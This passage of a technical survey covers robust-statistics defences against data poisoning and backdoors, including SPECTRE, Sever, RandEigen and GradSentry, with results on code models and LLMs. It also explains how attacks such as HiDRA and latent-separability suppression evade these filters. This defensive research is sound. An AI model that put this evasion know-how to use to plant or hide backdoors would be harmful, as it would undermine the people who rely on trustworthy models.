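In the last row, every direction has the same variance, so the top eigenvector is arbitrary and, in many dimensions, almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the poisoned direction. Entropy scoring doesn't help, because it gives equal weight to directions with equal variance, which reduces it to plain distance. In this example, the poison would lie about 3.5 standard deviations out in one direction after whitening. In 100 dimensions, clean Gaussian points have a squared distance of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the poison adds about 12.

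Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for SPECTRE, assuming that the clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian and that the poison is less spread out than the clean data in every direction. If the whitened groups are far enough apart, filtering cuts the poisoned share from ε to the order of ε³, or any higher power. The required distance is only of order √log(1/ε), which is about 2.1 at ε = 1% before constant factors, compared with the 10σ allowed under a variance limit alone. The guarantee also requires a sample of order d²/ε³, or about 8 million points for 32 dimensions and ε = 5%.

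### When a few missed examples are enough

Wang and colleagues studied *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. In their experiments, the server receives an average representation from each participant and uses SPECTRE to decide whose contributions to reject. Training continues for a long time because the data keeps changing.

Under these conditions the defence failed. When 15% of the participants were malicious, the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time on handwritten characters after 1,200 rounds, and 76% of the time on CIFAR-10. The filter caught most of the malicious contributions in each round, but the same model kept learning from the ones the filter missed. Wang and colleagues call this *backdoor leakage*, and they found it in all eight existing defences they tested. The 57 poisoned images that Tran and colleagues' filter missed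 did no harm because they trained a new network once, from scratch.

Wang and colleagues instead train a second model only on the contributions that pass the filter. They stop its training early and consult it whenever the main model predicts the attacker's class. With 15% malicious participants, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0.7% on the handwritten characters and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. The filter only has to make the poison rare enough that the second model learns its main task before it learns the backdoor.

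### A network that learned from the poison

These defences are circular because the network that supplies the representations was trained on the poisoned data. This partly helps, since a network that has learned the backdoor strongly will also separate the poisoned examples strongly from the clean ones. But a partly learned backdoor may be strong enough for an attacker to use and still too weak to detect, as with the 125 poisoned images in Hayase and colleagues' test.

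The circularity also gives the attacker some influence over the vectors. Defences of this type assume *latent separability*, meaning that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate clusters in the network's representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that this holds for a wide range of existing attacks. They suggest that the network may learn to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response overwhelms everything else in the image, or that it may learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut that ignores the rest of the image.

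The separation is not inevitable under either explanation. Qi and colleagues designed attacks that suppress it, and report that these evaded existing defences based on separation while keeping a high success rate, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Some earlier attacks had also reduced the separation, but most required control over the training process, whereas these required only the ability to contribute poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues had written that an undetectable attack would have to prevent spectral signatures from arising, and saw this as a barrier for attackers, but Qi and colleagues overcame it.

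Poisoned representations that lie among the clean ones barely move the mean and add little variance, so a better threshold would not help a robust estimator find them.

### Fixed features and hidden triggers

A defender could avoid the circularity by taking representations from a network trained earlier on other data. But that network has not learned the backdoor, so its representations do not amplify the trigger.

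Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested the spectral filter under roughly these conditions. They retrained only the last layer of a pretrained image network to distinguish between two classes. Their poisoned images look normal, have correct labels and never show the trigger, so inspection would not reveal them. The backdoor still worked. On average over ten pairs of classes, the retrained network correctly classified 98.2% of ordinary test images, but only 43.7% of source-class images with the trigger.

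Saha and colleagues told the defender which class was poisoned. That class contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter removed the 135 images with the highest scores.

| Pairs of classes | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 0 of 100 | 135 of 800 |
| One pair | 8 of 100 | 127 of 800 |
| One pair | 55 of 100 | 80 of 800 |

Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have removed 15 poisoned ones on average, and the filter removed fewer than that in nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned images apparently lay closer to the middle of the class along the top direction than typical clean images did. In the eight pairs where the filter removed no poisoned images, it raised the poisoned share of the class from 11.1% to 13.1%.

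This result is evidence against scoring along the top direction, but not necessarily against every robust method. The poison may have stood out in a direction where the clean images vary little, which is the case SPECTRE was designed for a year later. Saha and colleagues, however, think the method failed because the poisoned images were not separated from the rest of the class. If they are right, whitening would not help much either.

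SPECTRE has had mixed results against an attack on *dataset distillation*, the process of compressing a large training set into a small number of synthetic images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes the attack and tests SPECTRE against it, again specifying which class to search. SPECTRE separated the poisoned images well on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another photograph collection, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

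### Code models and a small language model

Le and colleagues tested spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The backdoor made the model give a fixed, reassuring description of any function that contained the trigger. The researchers used three types of trigger, poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and computed the representations with two code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

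By default, earlier work on code scored examples along the top ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were expected to be poisoned. Le and colleagues compared this default with 28 combinations of settings. At 1% poison, both the default and the best setting reduced the attack's success rate to zero for all three triggers. The table gives the success rates at higher levels of poison.

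| Type of trigger | Poison | Default setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Always the same | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied at random | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied at random | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The last column overstates how well a real defender would do. The researchers found the best settings by retraining the model after each attempt and measuring how often the backdoor still worked, which requires knowing the trigger.

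The best number of directions depended on the share of poison. At 1% poison, the backdoor succeeded 11% of the time on average when the filter used at least ten directions, and 98% when it used three or fewer. This fits Hayase and colleagues' diagnosis, because a smaller share of poison adds less variance, so its direction ranks lower among the eigenvectors. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better, but the backdoor still succeeded at least 76% of the time on average either way.

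The study also shows that *recall*, the fraction of poisoned examples removed, is a poor measure of a filter's protection, although researchers often report it. Its rank correlation with the reduction in attack success was only 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the correlation was close to zero at 5% and 10% poison. The share of the remaining data that is clean did better, with a correlation of 0.76. A filter with high recall may still leave enough poison for an attack to succeed. If 10% of the data is poisoned and a filter removes nine-tenths of the poison, about 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned, and an attack with 1% poison succeeded every time without a defence. However, a defender cannot calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

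Le and colleagues also ran a small test on a more recent language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. They poisoned 1% of the data.

| Type of trigger | Success with 10 directions | Success with 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to each function | 25% | 12.5% |
| Varied at random | 100% | 50% |
| Always the same | 100% | 100% |

The filter found most of the poison in every case. With the randomly varied trigger and ten directions, it removed about 96% of the poison, leaving 0.043% of the remaining examples poisoned, but the backdoor still worked every time. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training set. The success rates are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that the test included very few examples with the trigger, so the differences between the columns may not be reliable.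 The model is also far smaller than current commercial ones.

### Curated web datasets

Developers of large image models often choose their training data automatically. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reports that the pipeline for the image model DINOv2 selected 142 million images from 1.2 billion candidates by comparing their *embeddings*, which are representations from a network trained in advance. The vectors that a robust filter needs therefore exist before the main training begins. Gupta and Passerone suggest that SPECTRE could scan such embeddings, but note the computation required and the risk of missing subtly poisoned images with correct labels.

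Their own detector instead uses standard classifiers, trained to distinguish normal images from manipulated ones using embeddings from ImageBind, a network with 1.2 billion parameters. The best classifier trained on only 100 images and classified the other 900 without error. It also did well on two collections of face photographs not used in training. The detectors were less successful with a subtler form of manipulation, for which the test contained just 100 images.

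This is weak evidence about backdoors because the study tested only *adversarial examples*, images with small changes throughout that make a trained classifier fail, and not images with triggers. Unlike robust statistics, the detector also needs labelled examples of the attack.

A robust filter would be harder to use on a collection like this because the images have no class labels, so it couldn't be run on one class at a time. If 250 of 142 million images were poisoned, ε would be about 1.8 in a million and the attacker's allowance about 750σ, compared with 4.6σ for the same 250 images in one CIFAR-10 class. The DINOv2 pipeline already groups images by similarity, and filtering within those groups could reduce the allowance, but only if most of the poisoned images were in the same few groups.

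## Filtering gradients during training

A poisoned example can change a model only through its gradients, whatever its representation looks like. A defender can therefore run a robust estimator on the gradients, either to replace the average gradient at each training step or to decide which examples to delete.

### From accurate averages to an accurate model

With unlimited clean data, each training step would follow the average gradient of the clean distribution. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* that this average is a mean vector, so a robust mean estimator can replace the plain average at each step.

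Errors in these estimates don't accumulate over thousands of steps if the loss, the quantity that training minimises, curves upwards in every direction. Suppose each estimated gradient is off by at most β and the curvature is at least τ in every direction. At distance x from the best weights, the true gradient has length at least τx. As long as τx is larger than β, the estimate still points roughly the right way, so training stalls only within about β/τ of the best weights. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, that distance is 0.2. Prasad and colleagues prove a similar bound, in which the starting distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step and the remaining error is proportional to the error in the gradients.

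The proof assumes that the clean gradients have bounded fourth moments, that every step uses a fresh batch of examples, and that the curvature is neither too small nor too large. The curvature also limits how much poisoned data the method can tolerate. For linear regression, the largest permitted ε is proportional to the square of the ratio of the smallest curvature to the largest. If the smallest curvature is a hundredth of the largest, ε has to be below about 1 in 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

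In simulated linear regression with 10% contamination and 1,000 examples per dimension, the method's error stayed flat as the number of dimensions grew, while the errors of the alternatives rose.

Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss has many separate low points and many directions with almost no curvature, and training normally reuses the same examples. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proves a weaker result that also covers losses of this shape. It guarantees only that training ends at an approximate *critical point*, where the size of the average clean gradient is at most of order σ√ε, plus the training algorithm's own tolerance.

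When the loss curves upwards in every direction, a small gradient on clean data means that the weights are close to the best ones, so the model should behave much like a clean model on any input, including one with a trigger. This doesn't follow for a neural network, which can learn both its main task and a backdoor and still have a gradient near zero on clean data, because clean data contains no triggers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, even if the estimator meets its guarantee exactly.

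It also assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at every setting of the weights, and it needs on the order of d/ε examples. For a network with a million weights and ε = 1%, that is 100 million examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### Sever: train, filter, train again

Filtering at every step is expensive. Diakonikolas and colleagues also noticed that if deleted examples stay deleted, few of the filtering rounds remove anything. Sever therefore filters only after training has finished:

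1. Train the model on all the remaining examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the final weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Score each example as iterative filtering does, by its squared distance from the average along the direction of largest variance.
4. If the scores are low enough overall, return the model. Otherwise, delete high-scoring examples with a random cut-off and go back to step 1.

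Poison that has distorted the model is easy to detect at this stage. When training ends, the average gradient of the whole dataset is close to zero, so the clean and poisoned gradients must cancel out. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and the clean gradients average 0.5σ in some direction, the poisoned ones must average 99 times as much in the opposite direction, or 49.5σ. The gap between the two averages adds about 25σ² to the variance in that direction. Poisoned examples whose gradients are small or cancel one another do not stand out.

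The experiments used a simpler version that deletes a fixed share of the examples in each of a few rounds. One test trained a linear regression on a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. The researchers designed poison that simpler filters miss, to make the model always predict zero. With poison equal to 10% of the clean data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. The alternatives included removing examples with a large loss or a gradient far from the average. Most of the alternatives did worse than no filtering because they mainly removed clean examples.

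The other test used a linear spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, with poisoned examples from the attacks of Koh and colleagues.

| Poison | Rounds of filtering | Sever's worst test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3% |
| 1% | 2 | 7.34% |
| 3% | 2 | 13.53% |
| 3%, on the six hardest attacks | 3 | at most 7.4% |

At 1% poison, the worst errors of the other methods ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The third round mattered because the filter could not detect some of the poison at first. The model classified these examples correctly after the first round of training, so their loss and gradient were zero. Once the filter had deleted other poisoned examples, the retrained model misclassified these examples, and their gradients became large. An example's gradient depends on the current weights, so a single check can miss an example that would do damage later.

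Sever's theorems don't cover either test. The spam data has 5,116 features, so at ε = 1% the general theorem would require about 500,000 emails. The linear regression result requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, which is more than 10¹⁵ for the drug data. Both models were also linear, so the results are encouraging for the scores but provide little evidence about deep networks.

### The cost of a million dimensions

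A linear spam filter has a few thousand weights. Choudhary and colleagues say small image networks have about 300,000 and large language models have 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They estimate that finding the top eigenvector exactly takes about 150 seconds on one processor core in 10,000 dimensions, and the time grows with the cube of the dimension. At that rate, finding one eigenvector for a network with 320,000 weights would take 57 days. Storing the covariance matrix would take about 400 gigabytes, and a filter may need several eigenvectors at every training step.

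Existing implementations avoided this by splitting each gradient into chunks. They ran the filter on the first 1,000 coordinates of every gradient, then on the next 1,000, and so on, and joined the resulting averages.

Chunking undoes the main achievement of the 2016 algorithms, which was to keep the error from growing with the dimension d. Each run of the filter allows a mean shift of order σ√ε, and an attacker can cause a shift of this size in every chunk at once. If the shift is s in each of c chunks, the total shift is s√c. A network with 320,000 weights has 320 chunks, so the total shift is about 18 times the shift in one chunk. With 1.7 million weights, it is about 41 times. The shift again grows as √(εd), as it does for the median of each coordinate.

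Choudhary and colleagues built an attack, HiDRA, that exploits this, and tested it in federated learning with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The filter removed none of HiDRA's vectors. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. It fell by 70 percentage points on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10. In several cases, a model with over 80% accuracy ended below 10%. Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than 5% under the same conditions.

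The attack also worked with fewer resources. When 5% of participants were malicious, it still lowered accuracy by more than 70 points on Fashion-MNIST. When the attacker could see only the malicious participants' own data, accuracy fell by 86 points on MNIST and 65 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 26 on CIFAR-10.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental. They construct datasets on which a fast robust estimator of this strength could also be used to find the direction of largest variance quickly, and they know of no fast way to find it. However, they also cite approximate methods that take on the order of n²d operations for n vectors in d dimensions, instead of d³. For 100 vectors in 320,000 dimensions, that is about 3 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds, so chunking was probably unnecessary in a test of this size. The bottleneck is more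 serious when both the number of vectors and the number of dimensions are large.

### RandEigen

Two of the three researchers behind HiDRA then worked with Lee and colleagues on a defence called RandEigen. RandEigen keeps the basic filter but changes how it finds the top direction and when it stops.

It begins with a *random projection*, which multiplies every gradient by the same matrix of random numbers. This shortens the gradients considerably while keeping the distances between them nearly the same. With the paper's settings, the new length is 100 times the natural logarithm of d, or about 1,270 for a network with 320,000 weights. Unlike a chunk, each shortened vector mixes information from all the original coordinates, so the attacker can't shift each part separately.

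RandEigen then finds the top eigenvector by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the covariance matrix. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the top eigenvector. The two-by-two covariance matrix from the beginning of this report has its top eigenvector along the rising diagonal. Multiplying the starting vector (1, 0) by this matrix three times gives (2.5, 1.5), then (8.5, 7.5), then (32.5, 31.5), which points almost exactly along the diagonal.

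The other change is a *convergence test*, which replaces the preset threshold that the defender would have to derive from clean data. RandEigen stops when the largest variance changes by less than one part in 100,000 from one round to the next. It also stops after 2εn rounds, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n vectors are left. The defender has to supply ε but not σ, which is consistent with Jain and colleagues' proof that every estimator needs at least one of the two.

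RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the standard filter in 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times as fast in about 9,000. For the image networks, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per aggregation, chunked filtering took 32 to 42 seconds, and the plain average took less than a hundredth of a second. Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first estimator of its strength whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, but Dong and colleagues had proved a similar running time for entropy scoring in 2019.

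The paper reports tests against ten attacks, apparently counting HiDRA twice, once for images and once for text. The table shows some results from tests in which 20% of participants were malicious. BERT is a language model, trained here to classify the sentiment of sentences.

| Attack and task | Measure | No defence | Chunked filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDRA, MNIST | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
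| HiDRA, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| HiDRA, BERT | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Targeted attack, MNIST | Attack success | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Backdoor, BERT | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

The two backdoor attacks on image networks were weaker even without a defence, succeeding 20% to 35% of the time. RandEigen reduced this to 3% to 14%. When there was no attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

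All of these attacks predate RandEigen. HiDRA relies on a fixed threshold and on chunks, and RandEigen has neither. The tests therefore don't show how well RandEigen would hold up against an attacker who had studied it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1/12, the expected mean shift is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ,

where σ² is the largest variance of the clean gradients in the batch. At ε = 5%, the factor is about 188. The best possible error with a variance limit is of order σ√ε, or about 0.22σ. The factor also moves in the wrong direction, rising to about 900 at ε = 1%, although less poison should make the problem easier.

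The paper calls its bound near-optimal because it doesn't grow with the dimension, d. But the networks in its image experiments have about 2¹⁸ (262,000) weights. At ε = 5%, the weaker √(εd) rate for a median of each coordinate gives a factor of about 114, ignoring constants, so the dimension-free guarantee may be no better than the median's for these networks. For BERT, which has about 2²⁷ weights, √(εd) is about 2,600, and the new bound is clearly better.

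The main theorem also leaves out the random projection. A separate argument bounds the probability that the projection changes a vector's chance of removal by more than 0.11. This probability is at most 8/d^0.225, which is 48% for the image networks and 12% for BERT. As with the sample sizes in earlier proofs, the actual behaviour is probably much better than the bound.

The convergence test is harder to assess. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen to combine updates, calls the test a heuristic. Each round deletes at least the farthest vector, and usually many more. If the clean positions along the top direction follow a bell curve, the published rule would delete roughly 30% of 100 clean vectors in one round. The largest variance is then unlikely to stay constant to one part in 100,000, so the algorithm may usually stop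 because it reaches the limit on deletions. At ε = 5%, it reaches this limit when 75 vectors remain, which could happen in a single round. At ε = 20%, the value used in the main tests, (1 − 5ε)n is zero, so the limit offers no protection.

If the software follows the pseudocode, RandEigen may sometimes average only a small fraction of the clean gradients. This would do little harm when all participants have similar data, because their clean updates are also similar. That would be consistent with the small loss of accuracy. It could do more harm when a few participants hold data that nobody else has.

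### Submitted gradients and poisoned examples

Most of these experiments concern federated learning, where a malicious participant can send the server any vector. In centralised training, the developer holds the data and computes every gradient. An attacker who plants a poisoned example influences its gradient but, as Choudhary and colleagues note, may not control it completely. To reproduce HiDRA, the attacker would need examples whose gradients point in the required direction at every step, even as the weights change. The collapse in accuracy to below 10% is therefore evidence of what malicious participants can do, but it doesn't show that poisoned web pages could do the same.

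Centralised training is harder for the defender in other ways. When training is split among participants, each participant's update averages the gradients of many examples, which reduces the spread. With 60,000 training images split among 100 participants, a participant's average gradient over its 600 images has a standard deviation about 24 times smaller than that of a single image's gradient. For a filter that works on single examples, the standard deviation σ is therefore much larger, and the mean shift that an attacker can cause, which is of order σ√ε, grows in proportion.

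The share of poisoned examples also varies from batch to batch. If 5% of the dataset is poisoned and each batch has 100 random examples, about 6% of batches exceed the 1/12 limit in RandEigen's theorem. With 32 examples per batch, about 21% do.

Memory is another obstacle. Standard training adds up the gradients in a batch without storing them separately, but a filter has to compare them. For 100 examples and a billion weights, the separate gradients would take up about 400 gigabytes.

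Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen in centralised training against two attacks on small MNIST networks, with less than 5% of the data poisoned.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with RandEigen | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 87.0% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Subpopulation | 93.0% | 3.1% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

The defence worked because the poisoned gradients were clear outliers along the top direction. The paper states that attacks which barely bias the gradients are outside the defence's scope. It mentions an existing attack that gives poisoned examples nearly the same distribution of representations as clean ones, and acknowledges that the defence would fail if someone achieved the same for gradients.

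*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example on its own before a large language model is fine-tuned, so the poison has had no chance to influence the weights that produce the scores. It takes the gradient matrix of the model's output layer, keeps an eighth of the rows and columns, and computes the 16 largest singular values. The score is high if these values are similar in size and low if one dominates. Dong and colleagues' entropy scoring has a similar name, but it measures variance across many examples. Because *GradSentry* doesn't average over examples, it has no breakdown point at one half, and the paper reports that the method works with anywhere from 1% to 90% poison.

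GradSentry was tested against four backdoor attacks on four question-answering datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2 with 10% of the training examples poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 16 cases, and none of the backdoors worked afterwards. It also removed clean examples. On the WebQA dataset, its scores imply that it deleted about 80 clean examples for every 100 poisoned ones. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or roughly 6 to 14 hours for a million examples.

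Zhao and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples have more varied gradients because they teach the model its normal task and the backdoor at once. Answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Every attack made the model produce the same sentence fragment with a malicious link. An output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per word or word fragment in the answer, so it can have only a few non-zero singular values for a short factual answer but many for a longer one. If the score partly measures length, a backdoor with a one-word output would be harder to find.

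## Whether clean training data meets the variance assumption

Filters for representations and for gradients both assume that the clean vectors have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Some σ always satisfies this, because any finite set of vectors has a maximum variance across all directions. But the guarantee helps only if σ is small compared with a shift that would do harm, and most methods also require the defender to know σ roughly.

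### Limits too loose to help

Many systems scale every embedding to length 1. No two such vectors are more than 2 units apart, and their variances across all dimensions add up to at most 1. If that total were spread equally over 768 dimensions, σ would be at most 0.036.

The attacker's vectors also have length 1, so they lie at most 2 units from the clean mean. The variance limit therefore restricts them only when the attacker's allowance, σ/√ε, is below 2. With σ = 0.036, this holds when poison makes up more than about 0.03% of the data. If a single direction held 9% of the variance, however, σ would be 0.3, and the limit would have no effect until poison made up about 2% of the data. At ε = 1% with this σ, poison can move the plain average by at most 0.02, which is less than the theoretical error bound for a robust estimator, σ√ε = 0.03.

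*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows the same problem in practice. Between 10 and 30 honest auditors estimated how often a model gave positive answers, with 30% as many adversaries submitting false figures. Two standard robust averages broke down as the honest auditors' sets of queries became more varied. Adversaries can shift such an average from one honest value to another, which does more damage when the honest values are far apart.

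### A genuine subgroup looks like a poisoned cluster

Suppose most of the clean data has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, but 5% of it, perhaps text in one dialect, forms a group centred 6σ from the rest. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36σ², or about 1.7σ², to the variance in that direction, bringing the total to about 2.7σ². A poisoned cluster of the same size and position would add the same amount.

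A defender who measured the spread of the main group alone would set the limit at σ². Deshmukh and colleagues' l1 programme, with a cap of 1.21σ², would then leave the subgroup about a seventh of its weight. Iterative filtering scores points by squared distance, so it would be about 31 times as likely to delete a member of the subgroup as any other clean example.

If the defender used the correct limit for all the clean data, 2.7σ², the cap would rise to about 3.3σ² and the programme would keep the subgroup. But an attacker could then add a poisoned cluster of the same size, 6σ out in a different direction. The largest variance would still be below 2.8σ², so the programme would discard nothing, and the mean would move by 0.3σ.

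### Estimating σ from poisoned data

Defenders seldom have clean data from which to measure σ. The problem is worse for gradients because σ changes during training. Lee and colleagues point out that working out σ in advance for each step would require a training run on clean samples.

Some estimators do not require σ as an input. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that essentially the same filter works when the defender knows ε but not σ, with an error of the same order. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) handles an unknown σ by trying a series of guesses, if the true value lies in a known range.

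But a defender who doesn't know σ also doesn't know how accurate the result is, because the error bound is a multiple of σ. Not knowing the contamination fraction ε causes a similar problem. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) reports that no earlier method could give a valid confidence interval when ε was unknown. *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019) gives a method that adapts to an unknown number of outliers, but it requires the largest variance and the total variance of the clean data. Robust estimates of both exist, but they require stronger assumptions.

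If the attacker can only add examples, a defender who knows ε can at least bound the clean variance from above and below. The clean points are a share 1 − ε of the data, so their largest variance is at most λ/(1 − ε), where λ is the largest variance of the whole dataset. For the lower bound, the defender looks for the minimum that the largest variance can reach when a share ε of the points is removed. Removing the poisoned points is one way to do this, so the largest variance of the clean set can't be below that minimum.

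In the example with one group of 5%, this range runs from about σ² to 2.9σ². The true value is near the top if the group is genuine and at the bottom if it is poison, and it is impossible to tell which from the vectors alone. In both cases, the central inequality limits the error of the plain average to 0.38σ.

### Who gets deleted

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, than texts in White Mainstream English. A list of banned words had already cut the number of African American Language documents in C4, a large web corpus, by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the corpus as a whole shrank by about 8%. Both counts come from an automatic classifier and are probably too high, since human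 annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked.

None of these filters measures variance, and a variance filter would be less likely to remove very small groups. A group that makes up 0.07% of the data, about the share in C4 after filtering, would have to lie 17σ from the rest to add 0.21σ² to the variance. Rare poison is harder to detect for the same reason. Filtering one class or cluster at a time makes poison easier to find, but it also makes genuine small groups more likely to be removed. If the same group made up 5% of a cluster, it would add as much variance from only 2.1σ away.

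Shekhar and Shah (2020) explain in *FairOD* that outlier detection looks for rare examples, so it produces unjust results whenever belonging to a minority has nothing to do with the fault it is meant to find. *Picket* (2020) measures this by corrupting 20% of the records in two demographic datasets, filtering out 20%, and comparing the shares of clean majority and minority records that survive. Some detectors favoured the majority on certain attributes.

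The filter may also delete the examples that a model most needs. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) observes that corrupted examples and minority examples can both have a high loss. Some robust training methods ignore high-loss examples, while some methods for improving accuracy on minority groups give those examples extra weight.

Robust rules can put large groups at a disadvantage as well as small ones. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) trained models across four to six hospitals or regions, with no attacker, and measured how much each influenced the result. The study tested medians, clipping and similar robust rules, not covariance filters. On heart disease data, these rules gave the least influence to the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients. On images of skin lesions, they reduced the influence of the largest centre,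 which held 53% of the training images. The coordinate-wise median gave that centre about half the influence it would have had in an equal average, and accuracy, averaged over the types of lesion, fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. In both cases, the median-type rules gave less weight to hospitals whose updates lay far from the others. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the average, barely reduced accuracy in these clean runs.

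### Tests on embeddings

Anderson and Phillips tested robust estimators on vectors from real models. They asked ChatGPT to write 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean a branch of study. Four language models (MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT) then turned each occurrence of the word into a vector with 384 to 768 dimensions.

In the clean test, all the vectors came from the farmland sentences. The true mean is unknown for real data, so the researchers left out one vector at a time, estimated the mean from the others and measured the distance between that estimate and the omitted vector. In the contaminated test, up to 45% of the 400 vectors came from sentences with the other meaning, and the target was the average of all the farmland vectors. The table also includes two simpler methods. *Median of means* splits the data into ten batches, averages each batch and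 takes the median of those averages in each coordinate. *One-pass pruning* estimates a centre from half the data, discards the points in the other half that are farthest from it and averages the rest of that half.

| Method | Clean data, compared with the plain average | Second meaning mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative filtering | Much worse | Failed badly |
| Entropy scoring with a cap on deletions | About equal | Nearly matched the clean average |
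| Median of means | About equal | Clearly better than the plain average |
| One-pass pruning | About equal | Nearly matched the clean average, except on MiniLM |

No method clearly beat the plain average on clean data. The cap stopped entropy scoring once it had deleted more than twice the expected share of contamination. Without the cap, entropy scoring did much worse in both tests. The same cap barely helped iterative filtering. Other rules for choosing which points to delete along the top direction reduced iterative filtering's error on clean data, but made no meaningful difference once the second meaning was mixed in. Anderson and Phillips therefore suspect that the problem is the scores themselves, which depend on that one direction.

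Their threshold probably contributed. Their usual rescaling sets the average variance over all directions to 1. With 400 vectors in 768 dimensions, their corrected threshold is then about 8.3, so clean data passes only if no direction holds more than 8.3/768, or about 1.1%, of the total variance. That is a reasonable expectation for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, but the measurements below suggest it is not reasonable for language models.

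The results were similar for pictures of dogs mixed into pictures of cats, using 2,048-dimensional vectors from an image network, and for unpleasant words mixed into pleasant ones, using older 300-dimensional word vectors. Even when the sample had far more images than dimensions, only entropy scoring and median of means clearly beat the plain average.

These contaminants occurred naturally rather than being chosen to evade a filter. The second meaning of "field" probably forms a distinct group in the representations, since language models have to distinguish the two meanings. The experiments also measured the error of the estimated mean, not how many of the wrong vectors each method removed. The researchers set the expected contamination to its true value, which a defender would have to guess.

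### Where the variance lies

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, examined eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions share the variance. If the variances along the eigenvectors are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

This ratio equals 1 when one direction holds all the variance and *d* when *d* directions share it equally. In the middle layers of all eight models, the ratio fell to its lower bound of 1, so nearly all the variance lay along one direction.

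Even a much weaker concentration makes σ much larger than the standard deviation in most directions. If one of 768 directions holds 9% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the standard deviation in that direction is 8.7 times that in any other. At ε = 1%, the attacker's allowance of 10σ then equals 87 standard deviations in any of the other directions. Whitening corrects this only if the defender can estimate the clean covariance.

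Models differ in how concentrated their variance is. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the middle-layer variance in models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where individual values reached about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and it took hundreds of directions to account for as much of the variance.

Whether the variance assumption holds also depends on how the defender extracts the vectors. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the extreme values occur at a single position in the text and hardly change from one input to another. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them at the start of a text and on symbols with little meaning, such as full stops, and reports that they fade in the last layers. If a defender takes one vector per example, always from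 the same position, a value that all the examples share moves the mean but adds no variance. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled vectors from many positions, so their figures include differences between positions as variance and may overstate the problem for some filters.

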